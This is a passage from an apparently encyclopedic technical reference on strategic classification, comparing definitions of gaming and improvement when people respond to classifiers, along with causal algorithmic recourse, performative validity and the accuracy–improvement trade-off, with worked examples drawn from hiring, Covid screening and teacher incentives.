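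I(f) is even harder to determine when responses depend on downstream features. Suppose nobody has trained, half of the applicants are skilled, and portfolios show exactly who is. A trial finds that half are skilled after training. The company's classifier gives only the unskilled a reason to train. If training has no effect, I(f) = 0. If training makes the unskilled skilled and the skilled unskilled, perhaps by replacing good habits, I(f) = ½. The trial results fit both possibilities, and the company can tell them apart only if it recorded the participants' portfolios before the training began.

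### Four test cases

The rule that I(f) above zero is improvement and anything else is gaming gives odd results in simple cases.

If the company interviews everyone, whatever their features, nobody has a reason to change anything, so skill stays the same and I(f) = 0. Under the rule, this classifier incentivises gaming, even though nobody has changed their features.

Under the earlier equation Y := X − ¼X² + U_Y, going from 2 to 4 units of training lowers an applicant's skill by one unit. If the classifier rewards training enough to move everyone from 2 to 4, then I(f) = −1, and the change is again labeled gaming, even though the applicants deceived no one and did the training that the company rewarded.

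In the third case, half of the applicants gain one unit of skill and half lose one. This happens if Y = εX, where ε is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and everyone moves from X = 1 to X = 2. I(f) = 0, so the change counts as gaming, although everyone's skill has changed. If the company had a feature that revealed ε, such as whether the applicant had programmed before, I(f; x) would be +1 for one group and −1 for the other, but I(f) would still be 0.

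Finally, if 99 of 100 applicants only polish their portfolios and one trains and gains 5 units of skill, I(f) is 5/100 = 0.05, so the classifier incentivises improvement. If instead 99 applicants gain 0.05 each and one loses 5, the total change is 4.95 − 5 = −0.05, so the classifier incentivises gaming.

Under the formal definition, then, every classifier that fails to raise the average outcome counts as gaming. This differs from the informal account in the same paper, where Miller and colleagues describe gaming as a response that changes the prediction but not Y. In the four main cases, only the 99 people who polished their portfolios fit the informal description, and their case counts as improvement under the formal one. The mismatch does not affect the paper's main theorem, which concerns only whether I(f) is above zero, but it matters to anyone who wants to use "gaming" for a particular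 kind of behaviour.

### Prediction against outcome

The informal account involves a change in the prediction and a change in the outcome, but I(f) measures only the change in the outcome. The table below shows the combinations of these changes for a single agent. The table is original to this reference, and the names in it are not standard terms.

| | Outcome rises | Outcome stays the same | Outcome falls |
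| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction rises | Rewarded improvement | Gaming, in the informal sense | Rewarded harm |
| Prediction stays the same | Unrewarded improvement | No response, or a useless one | Unrewarded harm |

If all agents fall in the same cell, the first column counts as improvement under the formal rule and the other four cells count as gaming. The table has no row for a falling prediction because an agent who foresaw the fall would do better by doing nothing. She also would not spend effort or money on a change that leaves her prediction the same, so such responses in the second row come from agents who misunderstand the classifier, for example by training for one that no longer uses training.

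For a population, one can report the share of agents in each cell. If predictions rise for everyone, then in the third case half of the applicants are in the top left cell and half in the top right, while in the fourth case 99 per cent are in the top middle cell and 1 per cent in the top left. These shares are more informative than I(f), but they are harder to estimate because they depend on what happens to individuals and not only on averages.

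Góis and colleagues sort responses in a similar way when the outcome is yes or no. Their agents move only to turn a rejection into an acceptance, so the prediction always rises. An unqualified agent who becomes qualified has improved, and one who stays unqualified has gamed. If a qualified agent had to move to get accepted, they call it "wasted effort" if she stays qualified and "reversed incentive" if she becomes unqualified. Gaming and wasted effort both belong in the table's top middle cell because the outcome doesn't change, but they affect a bank differently. The bank gains when a qualified borrower who would have been rejected gets a loan, and loses when an unqualified one does.

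One worked example shows that the sign of I(f) can be a poor guide to how individual agents respond. Agents' causal features are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and each agent also has a hidden cause U, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. An agent is qualified if the feature plus ½U is at least 0, which is initially true of 62.5 per cent of agents. Agents are willing to move by up to ½. If the classifier accepts everyone whose causal feature is at least 0, the quarter of agents between −½ and 0 move up to 0. Half of them were already qualified and wasted their effort, while the other half improved. This raises the qualified share to 75 per cent, so I(f) = 0.125, and the classifier makes no mistakes.

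The linear classifier that is most accurate before anyone responds also uses a spurious feature. After agents respond, it accepts 87.25 per cent of them, including unqualified agents who make up 16.16 per cent of the population. It rejects no qualified agents, so 71.09 per cent of the population are qualified and I(f) is about 0.086. Both classifiers incentivise improvement under the rule, but this one also accepts unqualified agents.

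### Judging a classifier or judging an action

The positional definition classifies a single action using the graph, whereas I(f) also depends on the classifier, the population and its costs. The same classifier and the same action can therefore get different labels when the population or its costs change. Suppose again that Y := min(X, 1) + U_Y, and that a classifier leads everyone to add one unit of training. If all applicants start at 0, I(f) = 1 and the classifier incentivises improvement. If they all start at 1, I(f) = 0 and it incentivises gaming. Under the positional definition, the training is improvement in both populations.

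Conversely, I(f) can be computed for actions that the positional definition leaves unlabelled. If every applicant trains for one more unit and also polishes her portfolio, I(f) = 1. But this value applies to the classifier and cannot be used to judge the polishing.

How much a classifier improves quality depends on the population, even when the decision-maker knows exactly what produces quality, as Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues (2020) assume in *Maximizing Welfare with Incentive-Aware Evaluation Mechanisms*. Their "gain" is the average quality after agents respond minus the average before, which equals I(f) if quality is a noiseless effect of the features. In one example, three features contribute equally to quality, and the decision-maker sees only the second and third. Everyone has 0 on the first two, and the third is spread evenly from −10 to 10. Agents are willing to move by up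 to 1. A pass mark of 1 on the second feature alone moves everyone and raises average quality by about 0.58. A pass mark on the sum of both visible features, which seems closer to the true criterion, moves only agents who start near it, so the gain is at most about 0.03.

Papers do not always keep the two definitions apart. In the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, Podimata (2025) credits Miller and colleagues with first formalising the link between incentives and causal graphs, but then gives a positional distinction, between changing causal features and changing proxies.

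### What the definition presupposes

Miller and colleagues require a causal graph without loops. If skill and the portfolio affected each other at the same moment, the equations might have several solutions after an agent's response, or none, and Y_Δ(x) would then have no definite value.

They also require the noise terms to be independent, though I(f) is well defined even when they aren't. In the family money example, one more unit of training for everyone gives I(f) = 1 whether or not the company records L, but the company can't calculate I(f) without L.

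The model must also include every feature through which an applicant's response can change Y, because I(f) leaves out any gain in Y through a feature missing from the model.

The response rule Δ must be known and must give a single response. Suppose an interview is worth 1 to an applicant who is one unit short of the pass mark on X + Z, and a unit of either training or polishing costs her ½. Both are best responses. If all such applicants train, I(f) is positive, and if they all polish, it is zero, so the label depends on how they break the tie. This ambiguity is more common when approximate best responses are allowed. If polishing cost 0.55 instead, its net benefit would be 0.45, which is 90 per cent of the 0.50 from training, so either could be a 0.9-best response.

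The formula also omits any direct effect of a prediction on the outcome. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, isolate this effect in a model where features stay fixed. For example, a lender that predicts a high risk of default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. The average outcome then changes, but I(f) is zero because no borrower has responded.

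A prediction's effect on the outcome can be impossible to detect in records from a single classifier. If Y := X + ½Ŷ and the classifier always outputs Ŷ = X, every record satisfies Y = 1.5X, as if Ŷ had no effect and each unit of X raised Y by 1.5. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that the effects of X and Ŷ can be separated if, for example, the predictions are partly random, because people with the same X then receive different predictions.

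## Estimating whether a given person would improve

I(f) is an average over everyone the classifier scores. A rejected applicant who is thinking of taking a course wants to know whether it would make *her* qualified, and she may not be able to learn that even from a perfect estimate of the average.

Let X be 1 for people who take the course and 0 for everyone else, and let Y be 1 for people who are qualified. U is a fair coin, independent of X. Compare two models:

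Y := U

Y := X xor U

Here "xor" gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. In the model Y := U, the course does nothing. In the model Y := X xor U, it makes unqualified people qualified and qualified people unqualified. In both models, half of all people would be qualified if everyone took the course, and half if no one did, so no amount of records and no randomised trial could distinguish the models. An unqualified applicant who has not taken the course has U = 0 in both. Taking it would make her qualified in the second model but not in the first.

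*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a version borrowed from Pearl, in which a player bets on a coin toss. In one model she wins if her guess matches the coin, and in the other she wins whenever it lands heads, whatever she guesses. Her guess has no average effect in either model, but in the matching game a different guess would always have reversed the result. Emadi (2026), in *The Causal Description Gap*, combines m such pairs of variables in one system, which gives 2^m models that make the same predictions for every hard intervention on any set of variables but different predictions about what would have happened to individuals.

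Someone who knew the graph could tell the two course models apart, because only the xor model has an arrow from X to Y. But the same problem arises even when the graph is known. Suppose the course raises the share of qualified people from 50 to 60 per cent, and nothing else links X and Y. Both models below fit this description.

| What the course does to a person | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
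| Nothing, she is qualified either way | 50% | 10% |
| Makes her qualified | 10% | 50% |
| Makes her unqualified | 0% | 40% |
| Nothing, she is unqualified either way | 40% | 0% |

The course would help one in five of the people who are unqualified without it in model A, and all of them in model B. *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (2022) describes the whole family of models between these two, which give different probabilities that a person's outcome would have flipped. Ted's asbestos case has the same structure.

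The disagreement matters only if the company has evidence, such as a portfolio, about whether the applicant is qualified now. If it knows only that she has not taken the course, then under both models she has a 60 per cent chance of being qualified after taking it. The symptoms in the next example are evidence of the same kind as the portfolio.

### Cough drops and vaccination

*Algorithmic recourse* is advice on what to change to get a different decision, given to people whom a classifier has rejected. The usual methods look for the easiest way to get accepted. One of them, the *counterfactual explanation*, finds the nearest set of feature values that the classifier would accept. *Causal recourse* also takes into account that changing one feature may change others. Neither method accounts for the effect of these changes on Y.

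Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR), the method that König and colleagues propose, looks for the cheapest action that makes a good outcome likely enough. They illustrate the difference with a hospital that admits visitors who are probably free of Covid. V is 1 for vaccinated visitors, Y is 1 for visitors free of Covid, and S is 1 for visitors without symptoms:

V := U_V

Y := V xor U_Y

S := Y xor U_S

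U_V is a fair coin, U_Y is 1 with probability 0.09, and U_S is 1 with probability 0.05. So 91 per cent of vaccinated visitors and 9 per cent of unvaccinated ones are free of Covid, and symptoms are misleading in 5 per cent of cases. The hospital sees V and S and fits a logistic regression, which leads it to admit everyone without symptoms.

| Visitor | Probability of being free of Covid | Decision |
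| --- | --- | --- |
| Unvaccinated, symptoms | 0.005 | Reject |
| Unvaccinated, no symptoms | 0.65 | Admit |
| Vaccinated, symptoms | 0.35 | Reject |
| Vaccinated, no symptoms | 0.995 | Admit |

Suppressing symptoms with cough drops has a cost of 0.1 for a visitor, and vaccination has a cost of 0.5. If the aim is acceptance, the advice to everyone the hospital rejects is therefore to take cough drops. An unvaccinated visitor who takes them gets in, but her probability of being free of Covid is still 0.005.

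The advice also mostly stops working once the hospital refits its model. After a refit on equal numbers of records from before and after people followed the advice, the model rejects unvaccinated visitors whether or not they have symptoms. Cough drops then help only the rejected visitors who were already vaccinated, about 13 per cent of those rejected.

ICR never recommends cough drops, because they cost something and cannot affect Y. The earlier paper *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2021) required advice to raise both the prediction and the outcome, and assumed that the features predict the outcome perfectly. ICR drops that assumption and no longer requires advice to lead to acceptance. König and colleagues argue that this requirement is redundant when improvement already leads to acceptance, and otherwise rules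 out a real way to improve just because the predictor does not detect the improvement.

### Two improvement probabilities

The *individualised improvement probability* of an action a, for a person with features x, is

γ_ind = P(Y = 1 after a, given that her features were x before).

Whether a given person would improve is a counterfactual question, so answering it takes Pearl's three steps and the full structural causal model. The hospital doesn't observe Y, so it has to do the computation for both possible values of Y and weight the results by the probability of each value.

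The unvaccinated visitor with symptoms has Covid with probability 0.995. In that case U_Y = 0, and vaccination would have made Y equal to 1. With probability 0.005 she is free of Covid, so U_Y = 1, and according to the equation vaccination would have given her Covid. Therefore γ_ind = 0.995.

That last case is absurd and comes from the xor in the equation for Y. Suppose instead that U_Y is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a visitor is free of Covid if U_Y is at most 0.09 without vaccination, or at most 0.91 with it. This model has the same graph and gives the same results in every experiment, but vaccination never hurts anyone. Vaccination would have protected 0.82/0.91, or 90 per cent, of the unvaccinated people who have Covid, so γ_ind is now 0.90.

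An unvaccinated visitor without symptoms has a 0.65 chance of being free of Covid. Vaccination would change that to 0.35 under the xor model and 0.97 under the other model. The hospital admits her anyway, so she doesn't need advice, but no data could show which number is right.

*Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) proves that when a person changes features that have descendants, nobody can in general guarantee that the action will reverse the decision without knowing the true equations, however much data there is. The proof uses two three-feature models that agree in every experiment. But for the same person, had her first feature been 0, her third would have been 0 in one model and K in the other, where K can be any whole number.

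Their answer to this problem is to estimate an average over similar people, which needs the graph but not the equations. König and colleagues adapt it to outcomes. The *subgroup improvement probability* is

γ_sub = P(Y = 1 after a, given the values of the features that a cannot affect).

The features that an action a cannot affect are the non-descendants of the variables the person changes. Estimating γ_sub requires the causal graph, causal sufficiency and enough data to learn how each variable depends on its direct causes.

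In the Covid example, both Y and S are descendants of V, so no features are left to define a subgroup. The subgroup is everyone, and γ_sub = 0.91 in both models. If the hospital also recorded visitors' postcodes, γ_sub would be the average for people with the same postcode.

The hospital cannot use the visitor's symptoms if it has the graph but not the equations. It can still calculate what would happen if everyone were vaccinated, and among the people who would have symptoms then, the probability of being free of Covid is 0.35. But these people have symptoms despite vaccination, and most visitors who have symptoms now, without vaccination, would not be among them. Vaccination does not change a visitor's postcode, so selecting on it picks out the right people.

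This restriction can hide differences between individuals. In the running example, the two untrained applicants with portfolio scores of 2 and −2 would have expected skills of 2 and 0 if they trained until X = 1, and each estimate has variance ½. If the company counts a skill of at least 1 as qualified, γ_ind is 0.92 for the first applicant and 0.08 for the second. The subgroup version gives both of them 0.5, because the portfolio is a descendant of training and has to be ignored.

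Despite the name, both quantities are the probability of a good outcome after the action, not the probability that the action caused it. For example, the applicant with the strong portfolio already had a 0.5 chance of being qualified before any training.

ICR recommends the lowest-cost action for which the chosen probability reaches a target. At a target of 0.9, both versions recommend vaccination to the unvaccinated visitor with symptoms. At 0.95, the subgroup version recommends nothing, while the individualised version still recommends vaccination if the hospital believes the xor equation.

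### Whether the predictor notices

Someone who improves also wants the classifier to notice. König and colleagues prove that, given causal sufficiency, the best predictor of Y stays accurate when people intervene on causes of Y. To see why, write the prediction as a product, up to a constant:

P(Y given all features) ∝ P(Y given its causes) × P(effects of Y given Y and their other causes).

When an applicant trains, she changes the value of X in this formula. Neither factor changes, because skill still depends on training, and portfolios on skill, in the same way as before. When she polishes her portfolio, the second factor no longer holds, because the portfolio no longer depends on skill as it did in the company's records. This is why, in the earlier portfolio example, training raised the prediction for an applicant and her expected skill equally, while polishing raised only the prediction.

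It follows that the average score of the subgroup after the action equals γ_sub. (People must also end up with features that occur in the training data, or the predictor is guessing.) This gives a lower bound on the chance of acceptance. Let η be the share of the subgroup that the classifier accepts, where it accepts scores above a threshold t. Accepted people have scores of at most 1, and rejected people have scores of at most t, so the average satisfies

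γ ≤ η × 1 + (1 − η) × t.

Rearranging gives

η ≥ (γ − t)/(1 − t).

With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, η is at least 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. The guarantee gets weaker as the classifier gets stricter, and at t = 0.9 the same γ guarantees only a 50 per cent chance. In the Covid example, γ_sub = 0.91 guarantees at least 0.82 at t = 0.5. The actual figure is 0.87, the share of people who would have no symptoms if everyone were vaccinated.

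The ordinary predictor can fall short of the individualised probability, because it sees only a person's new features and the individualised probability also uses her old ones. König and colleagues give an example in which X₁ is 0 or 1, Y is X₁ plus a fair coin, and X₂ is Y plus another fair coin, with a maximum of 2. Someone with X₁ = 0 and X₂ = 2 must have had 1 on both coins. If she raises X₁ to 1, her Y is certain to be 2. But the predictor sees only X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 2, which three combinations of coins could produce, and one of them gives Y = 1. It therefore puts the probability that Y = 2 at two thirds. (The paper gives one half, but that seems to be a slip.)

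Their fix is a second predictor for people who reapply, which uses the old features, the action and the new features. Its average score equals γ_ind, so the same bound applies. Like γ_ind, it needs the full model.

### Experiments on simulated people

König and colleagues compared ICR with counterfactual explanations and causal recourse on four datasets, with 10 runs of 200 people each. Two are abstract and have three features. In "3var-causal" all three cause Y, and in "3var-noncausal" one is an effect of Y. "5var-skill" predicts whether a programmer is senior from experience, degree and three GitHub statistics. "7var-covid" predicts infection from features such as vaccination, body mass index and fever. The table compares the individualised versions of causal recourse and ICR, both with a target of 0.9.

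| | Good outcome: causal recourse | Good outcome: ICR | Accepted after refit: causal recourse | Accepted after refit: ICR | Cost: causal recourse | Cost: ICR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3var-causal | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 2.36 | 3.70 |
| 3var-noncausal | 0.24 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 2.24 | 3.00 |
| 5var-skill | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.10 | 10.38 |
| 7var-covid | 0.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 1.61 |

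On the skill and Covid datasets, the two methods that aim at acceptance had improvement rates of 0.00 or 0.01 at every target. On 5var-skill they recommended that people tune their GitHub profiles, and the classifier accepted everyone who did. On 3var-noncausal the rates were 0.17 to 0.25. Nobody could game the classifier on 3var-causal, but the rates were still only 0.41 to 0.49, because these methods stop as soon as a person crosses the threshold of 0.5, where the chance of a good outcome is about one half.

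Refits here are other models with similar accuracy, trained on the same data before anyone has followed any advice. The paper concludes that refits are unlikely to accept people who follow acceptance-seeking advice. This holds for three datasets, where refits accepted 60 to 86 per cent of these people. On 7var-covid, refits accepted 91 to 100 per cent of them, but only 61 to 95 per cent of the people who followed ICR. Gaming symptoms works on any model that relies on symptoms, until the hospital trains on people who have already gamed them.

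ICR usually cost more, but how much more depends on the costs the researchers assigned to each action. In 5var-skill, one step up in education costs 5 and one extra commit (a saved code change) costs 0.0001, so one step equals 50,000 commits. On 3var-noncausal with a target of 0.75, individualised ICR cost slightly less than causal recourse, 2.16 against 2.28.

The subgroup version of ICR sometimes fell short of its target. On 7var-covid, targets of 0.75, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 produced good outcomes in 61, 73, 81 and 90 per cent of cases. The subgroup includes people the classifier already accepted, who tend to do better than the rejected people who get the advice. The subgroup estimate is also too high for the applicant with the weak portfolio, whose γ_sub is 0.5 and γ_ind is 0.08.

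To judge whether advice improved a person's outcome, a researcher has to know that outcome both with and without the action. Nobody can observe both for a real person, so König and colleagues simulated people, kept their noise terms, and reran the equations with the action included. They wrote the equations themselves, inspired by a study of GitHub profiles for the skill dataset and a real hospital screening model for the Covid dataset. Because the same equations produced both the advice and the scores, the experiments test whether ICR works when its causal knowledge is correct, but can't show how often that knowledge would be correct for real applicants.

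### When many people follow the advice

The stability result treats an action as unrelated to the applicant's record, but a company bases its advice on that record. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, study what happens when many people follow advice and the company then trains a new model on their data. They call advice *performatively valid* if the new model still accepts everyone the old one would have accepted, whatever share of its training data is new.

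They show that even advice to act on a cause can fail this test. In their example, half of all applicants have a degree. Each applicant also has a level of autonomy, spread evenly between 0 and 1, which the company can't see. Applicants with a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, and those without one if it is above 0.55. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but among people without one, only the qualified are active. The company therefore rejects exactly the people with neither a degree nor GitHub activity.

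These people all have an autonomy of at most 0.55. If they get degrees, only those with autonomy above 0.45 become qualified, which is 0.10/0.55, or 18 per cent of them. The subgroup calculation gives 55 per cent, because GitHub activity is a descendant of the degree and so is left out. With a target of 0.5, subgroup ICR could recommend a degree to all of them.

Applicants who follow the advice and get degrees have the same record as those who had degrees all along, 55 per cent of whom are qualified. If a fifth of the applicants with this record followed the advice, and 18 per cent of that fifth are qualified, the overall qualified share is 0.2 × 0.18 + 0.8 × 0.55, or about 0.48. The company's new model rejects everyone with this record, including those who had degrees from the start.

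This cannot happen in the running example. When an applicant trains, her portfolio Z rises by as much as her training X, so Z − X = U_Y + U_Z does not change. Her new record therefore gives the same information about her noise as her old one, and knowing that she followed advice adds nothing. König and colleagues prove that advice to act only on causes is valid for a class of equations with this property, which includes linear equations with additive noise.

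Such advice is also valid if the noise is redrawn between applications. In their example, a psychiatric patient applies for a day out, and the weather and the questions in a short examination change from day to day. Redrawing the noise also removes the difference between the two improvement probabilities in the Covid example. A visitor who gets vaccinated and comes back a month later will have met different people in the meantime. If U_Y is redrawn, her probability of being free of Covid is 0.91 whatever her symptoms were on the first visit, and it no longer matters whether the xor equation is right.

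Advice to act on effects fails more easily. In the running example, suppose applicants are qualified if their skill is at least 0. The company accepts applicants if X + Z is at least 0, and advises the others to polish their portfolios until Z = −X. An applicant with X = −1 polishes until Z = 1. Polishing doesn't change skill, and 16 per cent of all applicants with X = −1 are qualified, so at most 16 per cent of those who polish are qualified. A new model trained on some of these people will reject applicants with X = −1 and Z = 1, who were exactly on the old model's boundary.

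Their experiments used five synthetic settings and one based on real college data, each with one cause and one effect of Y. They made the effect easier to change than the cause, and trained the new model on data that was one third new. In five of the six settings, the acceptance rate for people who had followed acceptance-seeking advice was 79 to 98 percentage points lower under the new model than under the old one. In the sixth, with nonlinear equations and multiplicative noise, it was only 1 to 16 points lower. The acceptance rate for ICR didn't change in any setting.

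They wrote the synthetic models themselves. For the college data, they took the graph from a paper by Harris and colleagues, fitted a linear model with normal noise, and simulated what each student would have done after following the advice. The data are real, but the outcomes used to score the advice come from the fitted model.

*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) models recourse over many rounds. In each round, the decision-maker publishes a linear score and recommends to each agent the action that raises the score most, net of cost. Actions are soft interventions on a linear causal graph. Features and outcomes change, the decision-maker refits the score, and the cycle repeats until the score stabilizes.

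The advice in this setup is chosen to raise the score, as in causal recourse, so agents improve only to the extent that improving raises the refitted score. Because the model is linear, the best action is the same for every agent and raises everyone's outcome by the same amount, so no one would improve more than the average.

They prove that the process settles if agents can't respond too strongly. With constants estimated from their data, the proof covers only response strengths up to about 10⁻⁸, at which agents would barely move, while the experiments used strengths up to at least 15. Full refitting settled within a few rounds at every strength they tried on credit card data from Taiwan, but on simulated loan data it failed to settle at strengths of 5, 10 and 15.

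The loan data come from a model by Karimi and colleagues with seven features: gender, age, education, loan amount, loan duration, income and savings. Avasarala and colleagues compute the outcome from the last four, and the other three affect it through them. Every feature is therefore an ancestor of the outcome, so no action in this test could count as gaming based on the changed feature's position in the graph, although reducing gaming is one of the aims of Avasarala and colleagues' paper.

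The Taiwan data describe 30,000 real credit card clients. The paper draws a graph over six features without giving a source for its arrows, and estimates their strengths by regression. For the outcome, it uses the probabilities of default predicted by a logistic regression on the same six features. The "true" outcome in this test is therefore the output of another classifier, and the paper treats a feature that merely predicts default as if it affected default.

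## When a classifier built on effects of the outcome rewards improvement

A company that advises rejected applicants can recommend training, but if it only publishes a classifier, the applicants choose what to do. A classifier that uses only portfolio scores doesn't necessarily reward gaming, even though a portfolio is an effect of skill. Podimata comes close to assuming that it does by describing gaming as something that proxy features induce.

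The positional definition depends on which feature an applicant changes, while the shortcut depends on which feature the classifier uses. These can differ because the best way for an applicant to raise a portfolio score may include training. Miller and colleagues warn against the shortcut and give a counterexample using the three equations of the running example.

### Costs that make training worthwhile

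The company scores applicants on the portfolio alone, so f = z. An applicant who changes her training by a₁ and her portfolio score by a₂ pays

½aᵀCa = ½(C₁₁a₁² + 2C₁₂a₁a₂ + C₂₂a₂²),

where C is a symmetric matrix chosen so that every change costs something. C₁₁ and C₂₂ set the cost of each change on its own, and C₁₂ describes how the two costs interact. She maximises z + a₂ minus this cost. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

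C₁₁a₁ + C₁₂a₂ = 0

C₁₂a₁ + C₂₂a₂ = 1.

The solution is a₁ = −C₁₂/det C and a₂ = C₁₁/det C, where det C = C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂². Miller and colleagues set det C = 1, so the applicant's features move from (x, z) to (x − C₁₂, z + C₁₁). Skill rises by as much as training does, and every applicant responds the same way, so I(f) = −C₁₂.

| C₁₁ and C₂₂ | C₁₂ | Change in training | Change in portfolio | I(f) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
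| 1.25 | −0.75 | +0.75 | +1.25 | +0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| 1.25 | +0.75 | −0.75 | +1.25 | −0.75 |

The graph and the classifier are the same in every row. The company sees the same rise in portfolio scores in the top and bottom rows, although skill goes up in one and down in the other.

When C₁₂ is negative, the two activities are *complementary*, meaning that doing more of one lowers the cost of the other. This could happen if a course included projects that an applicant could put in her portfolio. With the costs in the top row, an applicant who only polished would do best to raise her score by 0.8, at a cost of 0.4, for a net gain of 0.4. If she also trains, her net gain is 0.625. She trains because it lowers the cost of polishing, not because the classifier rewards it.

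When C₁₂ is positive, the activities are substitutes, perhaps because both take up her evenings. She then cuts back on training to make time for her portfolio. When C₁₂ is zero, training doesn't affect the cost of polishing, so she doesn't change how much she trains.

The idea of complementary activities comes from the economics of incentive pay. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers how closely a school should tie teachers' pay to test scores when the tests measure basic skills but not higher-order thinking. For teachers who don't mind risk, the best rate of pay per unit of basic skills is B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂, where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the school of one more unit of teaching in basic skills and in higher-order thinking, respectively. If both are 1, the costs in the table give a rate of 1.6 when the two kinds of teaching are complementary and 0.4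 when they are substitutes. If they are substitutes and B₂ is 2, the rate is −0.2, so the school should pay teachers less for better test scores. That would be a bad idea if teachers could lower scores at no cost to themselves, and Holmstrom and Milgrom note that in such cases it can be best to offer no incentive.

The company's problem is the special case B₁ = 0, because a polished portfolio has no value to the company in itself. Under the formula, the company should then reward portfolios exactly when C₁₂ is negative.

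In the teaching case, a classifier can also make the outcome worse even if it uses only causes of the outcome. Suppose a unit of basic skills adds 1 to a pupil's education and a unit of higher-order thinking adds 3. If a school scores teachers on basic skills alone and the two are substitutes, as in the bottom row, teachers raise basic skills by 1.25 and cut higher-order thinking by 0.75. Education then falls by 1, since 1.25 − 2.25 = −1.

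### Training as the route to a better portfolio

Miller and colleagues' applicants choose their training and their portfolio scores separately, and only the cost function connects the two. Yan and colleagues get improvement from the same kind of classifier without such a link in the costs. Their agents know the causal graph and foresee how a change to one feature will spread to the others.

Their example is the chain X₁ → Y → X₂, with

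Y := X₁ + U_Y

X₂ := αY + U₂.

In the hiring case, X₁ is training, Y is skill and X₂ is the portfolio score. The strength α > 0 measures how much the portfolio score responds to skill, and it equals 1 in the running example. The company scores applicants on X₂. Each applicant makes soft interventions a₁ and a₂ on X₁ and X₂, within the budget a₁² + a₂² ≤ 1.

Training by a₁ raises her skill by a₁ and her portfolio score by αa₁, so her score rises by αa₁ + a₂ in total. This is largest when (a₁, a₂) points in the same direction as (α, 1) and uses the whole budget:

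a₁ = α/√(1 + α²), a₂ = 1/√(1 + α²).

The improvement, a₁, is about 0.10 when α = 0.1, 0.71 when α = 1 and 0.995 when α = 10. No classifier could achieve more than 1, the improvement when an applicant spends her whole budget on training. At α = 10, scoring people on an effect of skill produces almost as much improvement as scoring them on its cause.

A large α isn't enough by itself, because α depends on the units of the portfolio score. The comparison above assumes that a unit of polishing costs the same as a unit of training. If the budget is instead a₁² + ca₂² ≤ 1, the improvement becomes

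α√c/√(1 + α²c).

With α = 0.1 and c = 10,000, the whole budget allows only 0.01 units of polishing, and the improvement is again 0.995. With α = 10 and c = 0.000001, the budget allows 1,000 units of polishing, and the improvement falls to 0.01. So the improvement depends on how far the budget can move the score through skill compared with how far it can move it directly.

The same reasoning covers some spurious features. In the running example, training also leads to certificates, W := X + U_W. If the company scored applicants on certificates alone, applicants with the original budget would put half of their squared budget into training, and their skill would rise by 0.71. Scoring them on the puzzle test, which reflects only aptitude and noise, would give them no such reason to train. In the graph that Góis and colleagues assume, all spurious features are like the puzzle test, so the shortcut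 is safe as long as the costs of changing causal and spurious features do not interact.

### Accuracy and improvement together

A company usually wants its classifier to both predict skill and raise it. Yan and colleagues measure accuracy by the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome after agents have responded. They show that if every feature is an ancestor of Y and the noise is additive, the same classifier is best for both purposes. It predicts Y from Y's direct causes alone, f = g_Y(direct causes), where Y := g_Y(direct causes) + U_Y and U_Y has mean zero.

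An applicant's U_Y is fixed, so raising f as far as possible is the same as raising her own Y as far as possible. She therefore picks the feasible action that raises Y the most, and no other classifier could lead her to a better one. As for accuracy, ancestors of Y carry no information about U_Y, so no classifier built on them can have an error below the variance of U_Y, which is this classifier's error.

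Descendants of Y carry information about U_Y, which is why a portfolio helps to reveal aptitude. Including them can make predictions more accurate, but it also gives applicants a reason to polish their portfolios. The comparison below shows this trade-off for the running example, with α = 1 and the budget a₁² + a₂² ≤ 1. The errors assume that the company subtracts a constant to allow for everyone's response.

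| Classifier | Mean squared error | Improvement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X (training only) | 1 | 1 |
| ¾X + ¼Z | 0.625 | 0.97 |
| ½X + ½Z (best predictor) | 0.5 | 0.89 |
| Z (portfolio only) | 1 | 0.71 |

Giving the portfolio a weight of ¼ achieves three quarters of the available accuracy and loses 3 per cent of the improvement. The conflict between accuracy and improvement is mild here, but Yan and colleagues prove that it can be severe or almost absent. Their proof uses two models that differ only in α, although the wording of the proposition suggests that a single model has both properties, which would be contradictory.

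In both, training and aptitude each have a large variance, 1/ε, and the portfolio's noise has a tiny variance, ε⁴. If ε = 0.1, the variances are 10 and 0.0001. Predicting skill from training alone then gives an error of 10, while predicting it from the portfolio gives almost no error.

In one model, α = 0.1, so the company has to multiply a portfolio score by 10 to predict skill. A unit of polishing then raises the prediction by 10, while a unit of training raises it by only 1. The classifier's error is 0.01, but the improvement is 0.10. Every very accurate classifier has this problem because it needs almost the same weight on the portfolio.

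In the other model, α = 10, so the company divides the portfolio score by 10. A unit of training still raises the prediction by 1, but a unit of polishing raises it by only 0.1. The classifier uses no causal feature, yet its error is 0.000001 and the improvement is 0.995.

The size of the conflict also depends on the variance of U_Y. If that variance is small, skill depends almost entirely on training, and the company loses little accuracy by using training alone and leaving portfolios out.

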